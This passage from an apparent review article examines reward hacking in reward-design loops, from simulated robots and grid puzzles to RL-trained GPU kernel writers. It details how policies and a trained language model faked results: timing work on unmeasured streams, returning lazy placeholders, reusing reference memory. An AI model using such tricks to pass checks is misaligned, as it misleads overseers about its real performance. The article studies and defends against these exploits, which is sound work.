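The fitness function for the humanoid task measures progress toward a distant target, so a robot that jumps scores as well as one that runs equally fast. If jumping is faster, selection favours it. With up to 400 attempts per task, the search also has many chances to find a reward that exploits a weakness in the fitness function.

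The exploits that survive in Eureka are therefore mostly those that neither the fitness function nor the training statistics capture. The language model that writes the rewards might recognise many of them immediately if it were shown them, so finding one in a final reward is weak evidence that the model can't recognise it.

### Letting a person describe the behaviour

Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka with human feedback in place of the reward reflection. A person watched the trained humanoid and wrote a comment in everyday language. The language model wrote one reward per round instead of 16.

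The first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalised falling and wasted energy. The person watching said the robot moved in a sort of forward squat jump, so the language model added a bonus for alternating the legs and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The next policy alternated its legs, but kept its torso so low that it looked like a duck walking. The model then raised the bonus for an upright torso and added a penalty for a low one, but the resulting policy hopped forward on one foot.

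To stop the hopping, the writer added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation. In the same revision, it dropped the penalty for a low torso, then restored it when the person noticed and asked for it back.

GPT-4 responded sensibly to each description, which suggests that the missing information had been the main obstacle. But each patch ruled out one strange gait and still allowed another. Longer loops also risk losing penalties unnoticed, since an automatic system that compared only the latest scores could easily have missed the one lost here.

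One of the patches, a penalty for jumping, was supposed to detect feet leaving the ground, but the two values it reads are forces at the robot's joints. The force sensor readings come later in the simulator's list of observations. The squat jump disappeared anyway, perhaps because of the other changes in that revision. Watching the robot can confirm that a behaviour has stopped, but not that the patch works as described.

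Ma and colleagues showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had no part in the research. One showed the policy trained with human feedback and the other showed the best policy from the original loop. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback, although it ran a little slower. The fitness function would have ranked the two policies the other way round, so it had been steering the search away from what people wanted. The comparison covered only one task and one pair of policies, and the method needs a person to watch the robot in every round. Still, the result is direct evidence that the original loop left flaws in the robot's behaviour that ordinary viewers could see.

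### Asking for safe behaviour in advance

On a real robot, behaviour that the score ignores can break the hardware. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the loop to train policies in simulation and then run them on physical robots. The paper points out that a policy can often raise its simulation score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. A reward that penalises such behaviour tends to score lower, so selecting rewards by score pushes the language model toward rewards with no safety terms.

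DrEureka asks for safety in the prompt from the start. The prompt tells the language model to consider terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the task, which the model can balance against the rest of the reward. The rest of the loop is unchanged. Adding safety penalties after the search would require someone to define them by hand, and a penalty that is too large can make the robot overly cautious.

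The system then prepares the policy for physical conditions that differ from the simulation. It tests the first policy under different values of friction, mass and similar quantities to find where it still works, and a language model uses the results to choose a range for each quantity. The final policies train with values drawn at random from these ranges.

The finished policies did well on real robots. A four-legged robot walked 34% faster and 20% farther, on average across several kinds of terrain, than one trained with a human-designed reward and human-designed ranges. The four-legged robot could also balance on a yoga ball for minutes. A robot hand turned a cube nearly four times as often as the human-designed version in the same period. The search for a reward did not use these physical trials, so they are a better independent test than the fitness function in the original Eureka study.

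The comparison with human designs covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the safety instruction. The instruction is also limited to qualities that somebody thought of beforehand. "Move smoothly" should discourage violent motor commands, but it wouldn't help with the kettle that never pours.

### A small test on simulated robot arms

A student project at Stanford examined whether a Eureka-style loop also makes a robot's movements safer. The students had a simulated robot arm slide an object to a target in one task, and pick up an object and place it elsewhere in another. For each task, GPT-4o wrote one reward in a single attempt and another that it revised repeatedly based on training statistics.

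Besides the success rate, the students measured how well an attempt's total reward correlated with success. They also counted action violations, which are commands to the arm that exceed a set size, and jerk violations, which are overly abrupt changes between consecutive commands.

| Measure | Sliding, single attempt | Sliding, revised | Pick and place, single attempt | Pick and place, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
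| Success rate | 14% | 64% | 37% | 52% |
| Reward-success correlation | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Action violations | 15.6% | 11.9% | 34.1% | 15.5% |
| Jerk violations | 8.8% | 14.3% | 31.8% | 24.4% |

The first sliding reward penalised the object's distance from the target and the size of the arm's commands but gave no bonus for reaching the target, so an attempt that stopped just short earned almost as much as a successful one. Revision largely solved this problem and reduced the number of oversized commands, but abrupt changes became more frequent.

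That pattern fits the idea that a loop improves what its score measures while other properties may get better or worse, but the project is only weak evidence for it. The project covers two tasks in one simulator and doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, so the increase in jerk violations from 8.8% to 14.3% on one task could be noise. Violations fell on the other task. The increase may also have occurred because a policy that succeeds more often moves more. The project is best read as an example of success and smoothness moving in opposite directions, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

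The students also tried adding fixed penalties for large and abrupt commands. On the sliding task, jerk violations fell to 4.8% and success was almost unchanged at 62%. On the pick-and-place task, success fell from 52% to 3%, the kind of excessive caution that Ma and colleagues had warned about in DrEureka. The correlation between reward and success there was still 0.99, which shows that a reward can rank a few successes correctly above many failures and be nearly useless for training.

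### What reward writers see in 2026

Some new systems still rely on training statistics. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward into named modules and keeps the useful ones from round to round, which addresses Eureka's short memory. If every new version scores clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns to the earlier set of modules and tells the writer about the failed attempt. The writer receives each module's values during training and the task score, but no video.

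MLREF's prompts keep Eureka's tips with small changes, and they also contain a question more closely related to reward hacking. Before writing any reward, the writer has to think of common ways a policy might seem to make progress without ever completing the task. This could help it avoid some exploits, but the question comes before training, so it isn't based on anything a policy has done. The same prompt tells the writer not to assume that behaviour must be "smooth, stable, or human-like", which is nearly the opposite of DrEureka's safety instruction. That makes sense if only the task score matters, but it also gives the writer less reason to object to a squat jump.

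MLREF can weaken some exploits without detecting them. It sets each module's weight using the writer's judgement and a measure of how closely the module's reward followed the task score during training. A bonus that rises while the task score falls will tend to lose weight. Like Eureka's selection step, this works only for exploits that reduce the score.

On 17 tasks from the same simulators that Eureka used, MLREF's average score was 25.2% above that of the best competing method for the tasks Liu and colleagues call locomotion, and 6.6% above it for manipulation. But MLREF came first on only two of the ten manipulation tasks. The comparison again measures only task scores.

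*RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) chooses which of a few finished rewards to use at each stage of training, rather than sending feedback to a writer. It copies a partly trained policy, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and compares the copies on a common task measure. Early in training the rankings were unreliable, because a weak policy had not yet reached the situations where the rewards differed. An early comparison could therefore lead a writer to repair a reward that wasn't broken, as could the short trial runs on the grid puzzle described earlier. On a cabinet-opening task, starting with a reward for early progress and then switching to one closer to the real goal gave a peak score of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for using the second reward throughout. The best schedule was different for other sets of rewards.

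Other systems do use recordings of behaviour. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, which revises rewards using feedback based on trajectories, the step-by-step records of what a policy did. CARD does not need to train a new policy in every round. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), a model that can interpret video critiques the movement of a simulated body driven by muscles, and a language model uses the critique to revise the reward. ROOT, the system for trotting robots described earlier, also uses a second model to watch videos.

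*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to break an instruction into smaller steps. After training, GPT-5 watches videos of each policy, scores every step from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. The reward writer, also GPT-5, receives a summary of these explanations. Lee and colleagues ran Eureka with the same model, instructions and computing budget, so the main difference was whether the reward writer received a description of the behaviour or only statistics.

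In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. Eureka's policy threw the package to the target. This counted as a success, and the training statistics showed the reward writer no problem. RDA's policy at first pushed the package with its torso, and GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching it. The writer then multiplied the main reward, for moving the package forward, by the contact measured for the hand touching it less, so the policy got no reward for pushing unless both hands were in place. With this patch, a thrown package would also earn none of that reward after it left the hands.

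Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate videos of the policies on how well they followed instructions, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka's success rate was slightly higher. The gap was much smaller on 12 shorter tabletop tasks, where RDA averaged 0.95 with a 90% success rate and Eureka averaged 0.87 with an 87% success rate. Training statistics seem to be enough when a robot has few ways to complete a task, but much less so when it has many.

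An experiment on two of the tasks suggests that video analysis was the main cause of the improvement. Lee and colleagues started from Eureka and added RDA's features one at a time. Adding the video analysis raised the average rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 55% to 83%.

These results support the view that Eureka's remaining exploits often persisted because the model writing the rewards could not see them, rather than because it failed to understand them. But RDA selects rewards by GPT-5's own video scores, so it lacks the protection of Eureka's separate fitness function. If GPT-5 mistakes an exploit for correct behaviour, the exploit can pass both the feedback and the selection step, and the central claim then applies more directly to RDA than to Eureka.

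The final ratings are not a fully independent check either, because GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-5 and may share some of its errors. Video ratings also barely separated the good and bad trotting robots in the ROOT study. For the package task, a short program could measure the hand-contact part of the instruction more reliably than a model judging video, because the simulator already records contact between each hand and the box.

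## Grid-world tasks: revising rewards with a list of known failures

Eureka's language model had to infer what had gone wrong from training statistics. In their grid-puzzle study, Wang and colleagues also gave the model names for common failures. The prompt included a short list of mistakes to avoid, and a warning appeared when the training results matched a known pattern, such as reward hacking. The researchers also ran the loop without the warnings and without the list, making this one of the few direct tests of how much a repair depends on telling the model in advance which failures to look for.

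### The puzzles and the loop

The puzzles come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. DoorKey, which the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page documents, is the key-and-door puzzle described earlier. KeyCorridor is harder. According to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, the agent has to search other rooms for the key before it can fetch an object from behind the locked door. Both games pay nothing for failure, and for success they pay

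1 − 0.9 × (moves used / moves allowed).

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, reads a description of the puzzle and writes a reward function. The function can use the agent's position, what the agent is carrying, the number of moves so far and short messages about events such as picking up a key. It can also store values until the attempt ends, so it can track whether it has already given a bonus.

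A policy then trains on the reward for 500 attempts, a trial run that Wang and colleagues call a probe. If the policy succeeds in at least 95% of attempts, the loop stops. Otherwise the writer revises the reward, up to three times, and a new policy trains on the final version for 3,000 attempts. The third revision goes into this long run without a probe, so the writer cannot correct its last patch.

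After each probe, a program checks three conditions:

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Learning plateau | More than 1,000 attempts, success between 10% and 70%, and a gain of less than 5 percentage points |

The plateau warning can never appear after a probe of 500 attempts, so only the other two matter here.

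The writer's feedback summary contains the old reward function, the number of attempts, the success rate, the mean reward, any warnings and the fixed list of common failures. The list has three entries: a ban on bonuses given on every step, an explanation of which number stands for which action, and a warning that small bonuses may be too weak. The summary is less detailed than Eureka's because it gives one total for the reward instead of a value for each component. It also contains no record of the agent's moves. If the agent walks in circles, the writer has to infer the problem from the success rate, the mean reward and its own code.

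### What walking in circles pays

The circling policy came from a DoorKey-8×8 reward that paid 0.02 points per forward step. The game's step limit shows how strong the temptation was. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) uses the same family of puzzles, and DoorKey-8×8 allows 640 moves. A direct route of 18 moves earns

1 − 0.9 × 18/640 = 0.9747

from the game. Even if all 18 moves counted as forward steps, they would add only 0.36, for a total of about 1.33.

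The tightest circle alternates a forward step with a turn. Over 640 moves, the agent takes 320 forward steps and collects 6.4 points, almost five times what it would get for solving the puzzle directly. A wider circle earns more because it needs fewer turns. The agent gains little by finishing quickly, since each extra move reduces the game's reward by only 0.0014 points, while even the tightest circle earns an average of 0.01 points per move.

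These totals somewhat overstate the incentive to circle, because training gives later rewards less weight. Wang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 100 moves away to about 37% of its value. Discounted to the start of an attempt, the tightest circle is worth about 1.0 point and the direct route at most 1.15. A wider circle, with two forward steps in every three moves, is worth about 1.3. So circling can still yield slightly more reward than finishing.

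The order in which a policy discovers the two behaviours probably matters more. Every forward step earns a reward immediately, while an untrained agent has to find the key, the door and the goal by chance before it learns that finishing earns a reward.

Other puzzles have shorter move limits, which reduce the gain from exploiting the bonus but don't eliminate it. *StructRL* (2026) gives a limit of 270 moves for two KeyCorridor layouts. An agent moving in the tightest circle there would earn 2.7 points from the same bonus, well above the game's maximum reward of 1.

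A one-time bonus removes the incentive to circle. Suppose the reward function gives the agent 0.2 points the first time it picks up the key and 0.3 points the first time it opens the door. The direct route now earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9747, or about 1.47 points. Walking in circles earns nothing by itself, and each extra move on the way to the goal lowers the total by 0.0014 points. Dropping the key and picking it up again also earns nothing, because the function has recorded the first pickup.

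Wang and colleagues compare such bonuses to the potential-based shaping described earlier, with a potential that rises each time the agent passes a milestone. The comparison is approximate because the writer makes no correction for discounting and often adds other kinds of penalties. But as with potential-based shaping, the agent cannot collect the same bonus twice by going around a loop.

### A repair without a warning

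In one published series of revisions, the first reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave one-time bonuses for the key and the door, but it also gave 0.01 points for every move the agent held the key while the door was locked. In the last fifth of the attempt, it deducted 0.02 points per move. An agent that took the key and then waited until time ran out would have collected close to 4 points, compared with about 1.5 for solving the puzzle.

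The policy succeeded in 29% of attempts during the probe. That was above the 20% limit, so the reward-hacking warning could not appear, and neither could the other two. The writer still removed the holding bonus. The success rate was 67% and then 78% in the next two probes, where again no warning could appear. The policy trained on the final reward succeeded in 99% of attempts.

In this case the writer probably acted on the fixed list, which included an instruction not to give bonuses on every step. It could find the offending line by comparing that instruction with its own code, so the repair didn't depend on the policy having fully learned the exploit. An exploit therefore doesn't always have to appear in a policy's behaviour before the writer can patch it, because the writer can also find a known type of mistake by reading the code.

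Wang and colleagues credit part of the improvement to new lines in the final code that track the agent's progress through each room. In the published function, those lines record the farthest position reached but never add anything to the reward. The total reward consists only of the game's own reward, the two one-time bonuses and a penalty for staying in one place for more than 60 moves. As with Eureka's faulty spin penalty, the description of the patch does not match what the code does.

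### Results on the puzzles

Wang and colleagues measured success over the last 100 training attempts and averaged it over ten runs with different random seeds. The table shows results for six of their nine grid puzzles.

| Puzzle | No shaping | Written once | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
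| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most where rewards written in a single attempt were unreliable and the puzzle had clear intermediate steps. On the small DoorKey puzzle, policies did well without shaping, and single-attempt rewards sometimes made them worse. In FourRooms, where the agent only has to navigate open rooms, all three kinds of shaping lowered the success rate.

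Agents with revised rewards got extra training during the probes. When Wang and colleagues gave the other conditions the same total number of attempts, success without shaping rose only to 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. Success with rewards written once stayed at 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8 but rose to 54.8% on KeyCorridor, so longer training accounts for some of the revised rewards' gain on KeyCorridor.

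Success is an independent score here because the game determines whether the agent reached the goal, and the reward writer can't change that. The improvements at the task are therefore real, but they don't show how many of the repairs removed exploits. In an audit of 49 revised rewards, Wang and colleagues labelled 17 as coding errors or misunderstandings of the environment and 23 as flooded with per-step bonuses. Flooding was the most common problem on tasks with simulated robots. Misunderstandings were the most common on the grid puzzles, so fixing ordinary mistakes may account for much of the improvement there.

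### Taking the names away

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback to find out which mattered. One version gave the writer only the numbers and asked for a better reward. Another also included the fixed list of failures, but not the live warnings.

| Feedback to the writer | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
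| Numbers, fixed list and live warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

When the model received only numbers as feedback, three chances to revise the reward left performance on KeyCorridor about the same as with no shaping. The same model wrote the rewards in every condition, and its feedback showed that the policy was failing. Adding three lines of advice raised the average by 59 percentage points, and adding the live warnings raised it by another 16.

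This suggests that the writer repairs failures that the prompt describes. A low success rate has many possible causes, and the code of a bad reward can look reasonable. For example, a bonus for moving forward seems like encouragement, but the agent can collect it forever. Once the prompt describes that failure, the writer only has to check whether its own reward fits the description.

However, the list contains facts and advice as well as the names of failures. Its second entry states what the action numbers mean, and its third recommends tracking the agent's position. A writer that had confused "turn left" with "move left" could use the second entry to correct the error without recognising any kind of failure. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of naming a problem from that of supplying the answer. It also didn't include an exploit that was missing from the list, which would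 have been the most direct test of the central claim.

The audit gives a rough idea of how well a model recognises these failures when given the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the same 49 rewards into the researchers' categories. It identified all 17 of the coding errors and misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 flooded rewards, placing the other eight in rare or mixed categories. Wang and colleagues, who assigned the reference labels themselves, attribute this to unclear boundaries between the categories. Still, all the misses were flooded rewards, the category closest to reward hacking, even though the model had a label for it.

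### Measuring incentives in a cooking game

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) used direct measurements of what a reward encourages instead of a list of names. Its experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two chefs prepare soup together. In one kitchen, a counter separates the chefs, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions scores, but the game's built-in shaping reward gives 5 points for picking up any cooked soup. Policies trained with this shaping reward delivered 407 soups in 150 test games. None of the soups scored, and 386 contained a single onion.

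The researchers' diagnostic program takes a recorded game state and simulates the next step twice, once with the chef acting and once with the chef standing still. The difference in reward is the incentive to act. Under the built-in reward shaping, the incentive to pick up a worthless soup was +5, which reveals the exploit because it should be zero or negative.

Two repair agents, both using GPT-6.1 Sol, then revised the reward. Both had access to the source code, training records and short test runs, but only one received the measurements and instructions to look for bad incentives. Policies trained on that agent's final reward scored 87.2, compared with 37.3 for policies trained on the other agent's. On a foraging task in which two agents must collect food together, the scores were 0.882 and 0.747 on a scale from 0 to 1.

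The repair took more than one patch. Penalising worthless soups stopped the exploit, but the chefs then scored nothing. The exploit had hidden a second problem, that the chef supplying the ingredients had no incentive to do so. The chefs succeeded after the writer also gave both of them credit when either put a useful ingredient in the pot.

In a second kitchen, the agent without measurements added terms for valid and invalid cooking on its own and scored 372.1, close to the other agent's 380.4. A capable reward writer can therefore sometimes recognise a bad incentive that nobody has pointed out, at least when it can read the game's source code. The experiment is small, with one search per condition and five training runs for each final reward. Urgun and Gungor also designed the measurements for each task in advance, so they had chosen which incentives to examine.

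### Reasons for caution about the grid-world result

Wang and colleagues' controls don't establish that the writer can repair a failure only when it has the right words. The gap between giving the writer the fixed list and giving it only numbers was clear on KeyCorridor, with a 95% interval of 32 to 84 points. On DoorKey-8×8 the interval ran from −11 to 48, so the list may have made no difference there.

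The added value of the live warnings is especially uncertain, because Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on either puzzle between the full system and the fixed list alone. On DoorKey-8×8, one of the ten runs with only the fixed list ended at 1% success, while the other nine averaged about 97%, about the same as the full system. Wang and colleagues note that the full system reached 100% on the seed that failed. A warning may have prevented a failure there, but one case is too few to rule out luck.

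Sampling several rewards and keeping the best was also competitive. With the same training budget, Wang and colleagues had the writer produce three independent rewards, tested each in a probe and trained on the winner. Selection reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup, while revision reached 97.6%, 86.7% and 24.3%. None of the differences was statistically significant. As in Eureka, selection can remove an exploit that nobody has recognised, but it needs at least one good candidate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the KeyCorridor candidates often had the same flaws.

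Choosing among several rewards works on DoorKey-8×8 because success there depends heavily on which reward is used. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained policies on every combination of five written rewards and five random seeds. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an interval of 66% to 100%. Having the same language model write a second reward can therefore make a large difference, even if nobody diagnoses what was wrong with the first.

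KeyCorridor is much less predictable. In the main experiment, eight of the ten revised runs averaged almost 100% success, but one ended at 19% and another at 50%. Wang and colleagues reran the same default procedure for their other tests, with three to five seeds each time. Its average success was 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%, all well below the main experiment's average of 86.7%. A single comparison on this puzzle with only a few seeds is therefore weak evidence.

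### False alarms

The reward-hacking warning can also appear when there is no exploit. Suppose a policy has learned to take the key and open the door every time, but reaches the goal in only one attempt out of ten. With one-time bonuses of 0.2 and 0.3 points, its mean reward is about 0.6 and its success rate is 10%. This triggers the warning, although the policy is making progress and might only need more training. The prompt recommends bonuses of this size, so such cases should not be unusual. A writer that acts on the warning may remove the bonuses that were helping.

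Wang and colleagues tested for this effect by switching off one warning at a time. Without the reward-hacking warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% in a test with three seeds, while success on DoorKey-8×8 barely changed, from 93% to 95%. They conclude that false alarms had been triggering unnecessary revisions.

In the same test, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18% when the plateau warning was switched off, even though that warning could never appear in a 500-attempt probe. Since a change that did nothing was followed by a 53-point drop, the 29-point rise could also be chance. In another test, the researchers raised the reward limit for the warning from 0.5 to 1.0, which should prevent some false alarms, but success on KeyCorridor fell slightly, from 53% to 48%.

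The clearest false alarms occurred outside the grid worlds. Wang and colleagues tried the loop on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. These tasks have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every policy. Rewards on HalfCheetah were around 2,000 points. High reward with no success met the condition for reward hacking in every round, and each time the writer removed useful parts of the reward.

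The writer could not tell that the warning was wrong, and it accepted the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues suggest that a blunt label such as "REWARD HACKING DETECTED" may itself encourage overcorrection. Giving the writer names for failures may therefore lead it to repair a failure that does not exist.

It is harder to show that the faulty warnings lowered the final scores. HalfCheetah averaged 2,040 points with them and 2,190 with a reward written once, a small gap given how widely the runs varied. Hopper scored 525 with the faulty warnings, slightly above the 485 with a reward written once. But a policy trained on Hopper's ordinary reward for the same total number of attempts reached 882, so the revisions were a poor use of training time.

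The researchers then replaced the success-based warnings with ones that compared the first and second halves of each probe. The writer now received a warning only if the total reward fell by more than 10% or changed by less than 5% between the halves. This ended the false reports of reward hacking, but the scores did not reliably improve.

### The warning needs a true success rate

The warning misfired on locomotion because those tasks had no true success rate to compare with the reward. The grid-world games provide one, so the hardest part of recognizing an exploit is already done when the writer receives feedback. The writer then only has to find the responsible line in a short program it wrote itself.

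Even a true success rate reveals only exploits that prevent success. Under the forward-step bonus, an agent could walk in tight circles for 500 moves and then take the 18-move route to the goal. The circling would add 5 points to the shaped reward but lower the game's own reward from 0.97 to 0.27. A policy that always did this would succeed 100% of the time, so no warning would appear and the loop would stop without fixing the exploit. The game's own reward would reveal the delay, but the only numbers the writer receives are the success rate and the mean shaped reward.

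Many real tasks lack even this kind of success rate. The Gran Turismo loop, for example, had no independent score during its search. If a program recorded the success rate there as zero, as it did on HalfCheetah, every fair driver with a high reward would trigger the warning.

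## GPU kernel training: remembering past exploits

CUDA-L1, a system that trains a language model to write fast code for graphics processors, keeps a growing list of known exploits, whereas the list of known failures in the grid-world experiments was fixed. When a result looks suspicious, a second model is given the most similar exploits from the list and checks the code. This makes repeated exploits easier to catch but helps much less with new ones. People have also done most of the recognising and patching of exploits in this field, so these cases provide limited evidence about what language models fail to notice.

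### The task and its verifier

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in modern AI systems. A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, and two kernels that give the same answer can differ greatly in speed. Few programmers can write fast kernels, so researchers train language models to do it. The usual benchmark is KernelBench, a set of 250 calculations written in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks. For each calculation, the policy receives the PyTorch code (the reference) and writes a replacement that should give the same output in less time.

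The verifier compiles the new code, compares its output with the reference's output on random inputs, and times both versions. In its simplest form, the reward is

speedup = reference time / kernel time,

and code that crashes or gives the wrong output earns nothing.

Both measurements have gaps, although the reward looks unusually objective. Random inputs cover only some cases, and the comparison has to allow small differences because fast arithmetic rounds numbers differently, so slightly wrong output can pass. The timer misses any work done before it starts or after it stops. The policy's code may also run alongside the verifier's, where it could interfere with the clock. Neither measurement checks that the policy has written a kernel at all.

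### How CUDA-L1 checks a suspicious result

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, first trained the language model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,105 working kernels, then on its own successful attempts. Only the last stage rewarded speed. In that stage, each prompt included several earlier kernels with their speedups, selected to favour fast ones, and the model had to explain the differences before writing a new version. If an exploit passes the checks, training makes the model more likely to repeat it, and later prompts may include it as an example of a fast kernel.

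To time kernels reliably, the system gives each one exclusive use of a GPU for 30 minutes and interleaves its runs with the reference's in random order. If the speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, the system repeats the measurement on a second GPU and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. The repeat measurement removes false speedups caused by unstable hardware, but it wouldn't remove most exploits, because a kernel that keeps work out of the measured time on one GPU will also do so on another.

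The defence against exploits has four parts:

1. When the reward jumps sharply, a second language model reads the code and judges whether it exploits the verifier.
2. To help with this judgement, the system retrieves the three most similar exploits from a database and adds them to the checking model's prompt.
3. Each newly detected kind of exploit goes into the database.
4. The system cuts down very large rewards before using them for training.

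*CUDA-L1* (2025), a blog post by DeepReinforce, which built the system, reports that the checking model was DeepSeek-R1, the database held more than 500 patterns, and detection accuracy was over 60%. Showing the model similar cases improved its accuracy by 25%. It is unclear what accuracy means here, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the examples helped, much as the fixed list did on the grid puzzles.

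The fourth part, reward smoothing, is simple arithmetic. If μ is the average reward and σ its standard deviation, a reward r becomes

(r − μ) / σ, limited to the range from −1.5 to 1.5.

Suppose the average speedup is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A kernel with a genuine speedup of 1.8 gets the maximum reward of 1.5, and so does a kernel with a fake speedup of 18, which would have scored 42 without the limit. The limit keeps one fake result from making the differences between genuine speedups negligible, but training still encourages the exploit because it earns the maximum reward.

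The limit makes no difference when an exploit is the only kernel written for a task that earns a reward. The training algorithm compares kernels written for the same task and rescales their rewards again within that group. If seven of eight kernels fail and the eighth uses an exploit, its reward is √7 (about 2.65) standard deviations above the group's average, whether that reward was 1.5 or 42. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe this problem from their own kernel training. When a model rarely writes a correct kernel, exploits may be the only attempts that earn anything, and rescaling then reinforces them disproportionately.

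### What the database can and cannot catch

A policy in training tends to produce a successful exploit many times, and CUDA-L1's design suits this repetition. The system compares the structure of the code, so once an exploit is in the database, a copy with renamed variables should still match it.

With a new kind of exploit, the three most similar cases may be irrelevant, and the checking model has to recognise the exploit unaided. If it fails, the exploit doesn't enter the database, and the next copy gets no more scrutiny than the first. Exploits that the model misses only by chance would soon enter the database as copies kept appearing, but any that it consistently fails to recognise would stay out unless a person added them. The 60% figure doesn't show whether there are exploits that the model consistently misses.

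An exploit can also avoid the check by growing slowly. Li and colleagues give no exact size for a suspicious jump, though the blog post mentions speedups above 10 for simple operations. Suppose a policy learns to move a little more work out of the timed interval with each new version, raising the apparent speedup by 20%. After six versions, the speedup is 1.2⁶, or about 2.99. No version comes close to doubling the previous best, and the total is still below 3, so even the rule for repeating measurements never applies.

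The size of a jump is also a poor guide to whether the result is legitimate. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The reference code builds the full 4,096 × 4,096 diagonal matrix, which is almost all zeros. CUDA-L1's policy replaced this with one line that multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which was 64 times faster. This is a real improvement, but a check that flags large jumps would treat it as suspicious.

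CUDA-L1's largest speedup, a factor of 120, is harder to classify. The task's settings make the output zero for every input. The policy's code detects the setting responsible and returns zeros without doing the calculation. The answer is correct, and DeepReinforce presents it as the system's most impressive speedup. But Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, removed tasks that a constant output can solve from their version of KernelBench, because such tasks distort performance measurements. Whether the zeros count as an exploit depends on what the task was meant to test, which a checking model can't determine by reading the code more carefully.

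### Exploits that outsiders found

CUDA-L1's most widespread exploit manipulated the timing of kernels. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, but KernelBench placed its start and end timing markers only in the main stream. The policy learned to create extra streams and run its work there, so the timer could stop before the work had finished. Of the 250 kernels, 82 did this, for a fake overall speedup of 18x. The researchers found the exploit during initial training and changed the verifier to wait for the extra streams before stopping the timer.

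The researchers found two more exploits themselves. The policy made tasks smaller by lowering settings such as the number of inputs per batch. It also stored results by memory address and returned an old result when the same address was reused. Old results should fail the comparison with the correct output, but a few were close enough to pass. The published training prompt forbids both practices.

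GitHub users found a fourth exploit, lazy evaluation. The kernel returns a placeholder that holds the inputs, and the calculation runs only when the verifier compares the outputs, after timing has stopped. The researchers then added a check that the output is an ordinary PyTorch array with its own memory on the right device, which should also reject other kinds of placeholder. The July 2025 blog post lists only the other three exploits, but the current version of the paper includes this one and credits the users.

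Lazy evaluation is the best evidence that CUDA-L1's own defences missed an exploit that others found. A gradual rise in measured speedup can't explain the miss, because a kernel that does almost no work while it is being timed should show an enormous jump. But it is unclear whether the checking model examined such kernels and accepted them, so the case doesn't prove that the model was unable to recognise the exploit.

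Wafer, a start-up that works with AI-written kernels, adopted DeepReinforce's improved checks and later found a faulty kernel that had passed them. The kernel used more fast memory than the GPU allowed, so its output depended on whatever data happened to be there. People noticed because the reported speed looked wrong. Wafer's new check requires the outputs of repeated runs to match bit for bit.

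Sakana AI had a similar problem in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models in an evolutionary search for faster kernels, without training the models. Soon after the company announced very large speedups, outside users tested the published kernels and found that some of the gains were false. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

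Baronio and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind in KernelBench. The verifier ran the reference immediately before the new kernel, so the new kernel's output could reuse the memory that held the reference's answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the output still passed, because correct values already filled the rest. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first. Sakana's researchers also repaired their own evaluation code. In a follow-up paper later in 2025, Robert Lange and colleagues introduced a benchmark with more varied tests and used language models to screen out faulty kernels.

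### Repairs that people wrote

Kevin, the model that Baronio and colleagues trained, received a reward of 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct kernel. Copying the reference therefore earned 1.3, while a correct original kernel that ran at half the reference's speed earned only 0.8. In early experiments, a small model often copied the reference, inherited its code, or wrote a broken kernel with code that fell back on PyTorch if the kernel failed.

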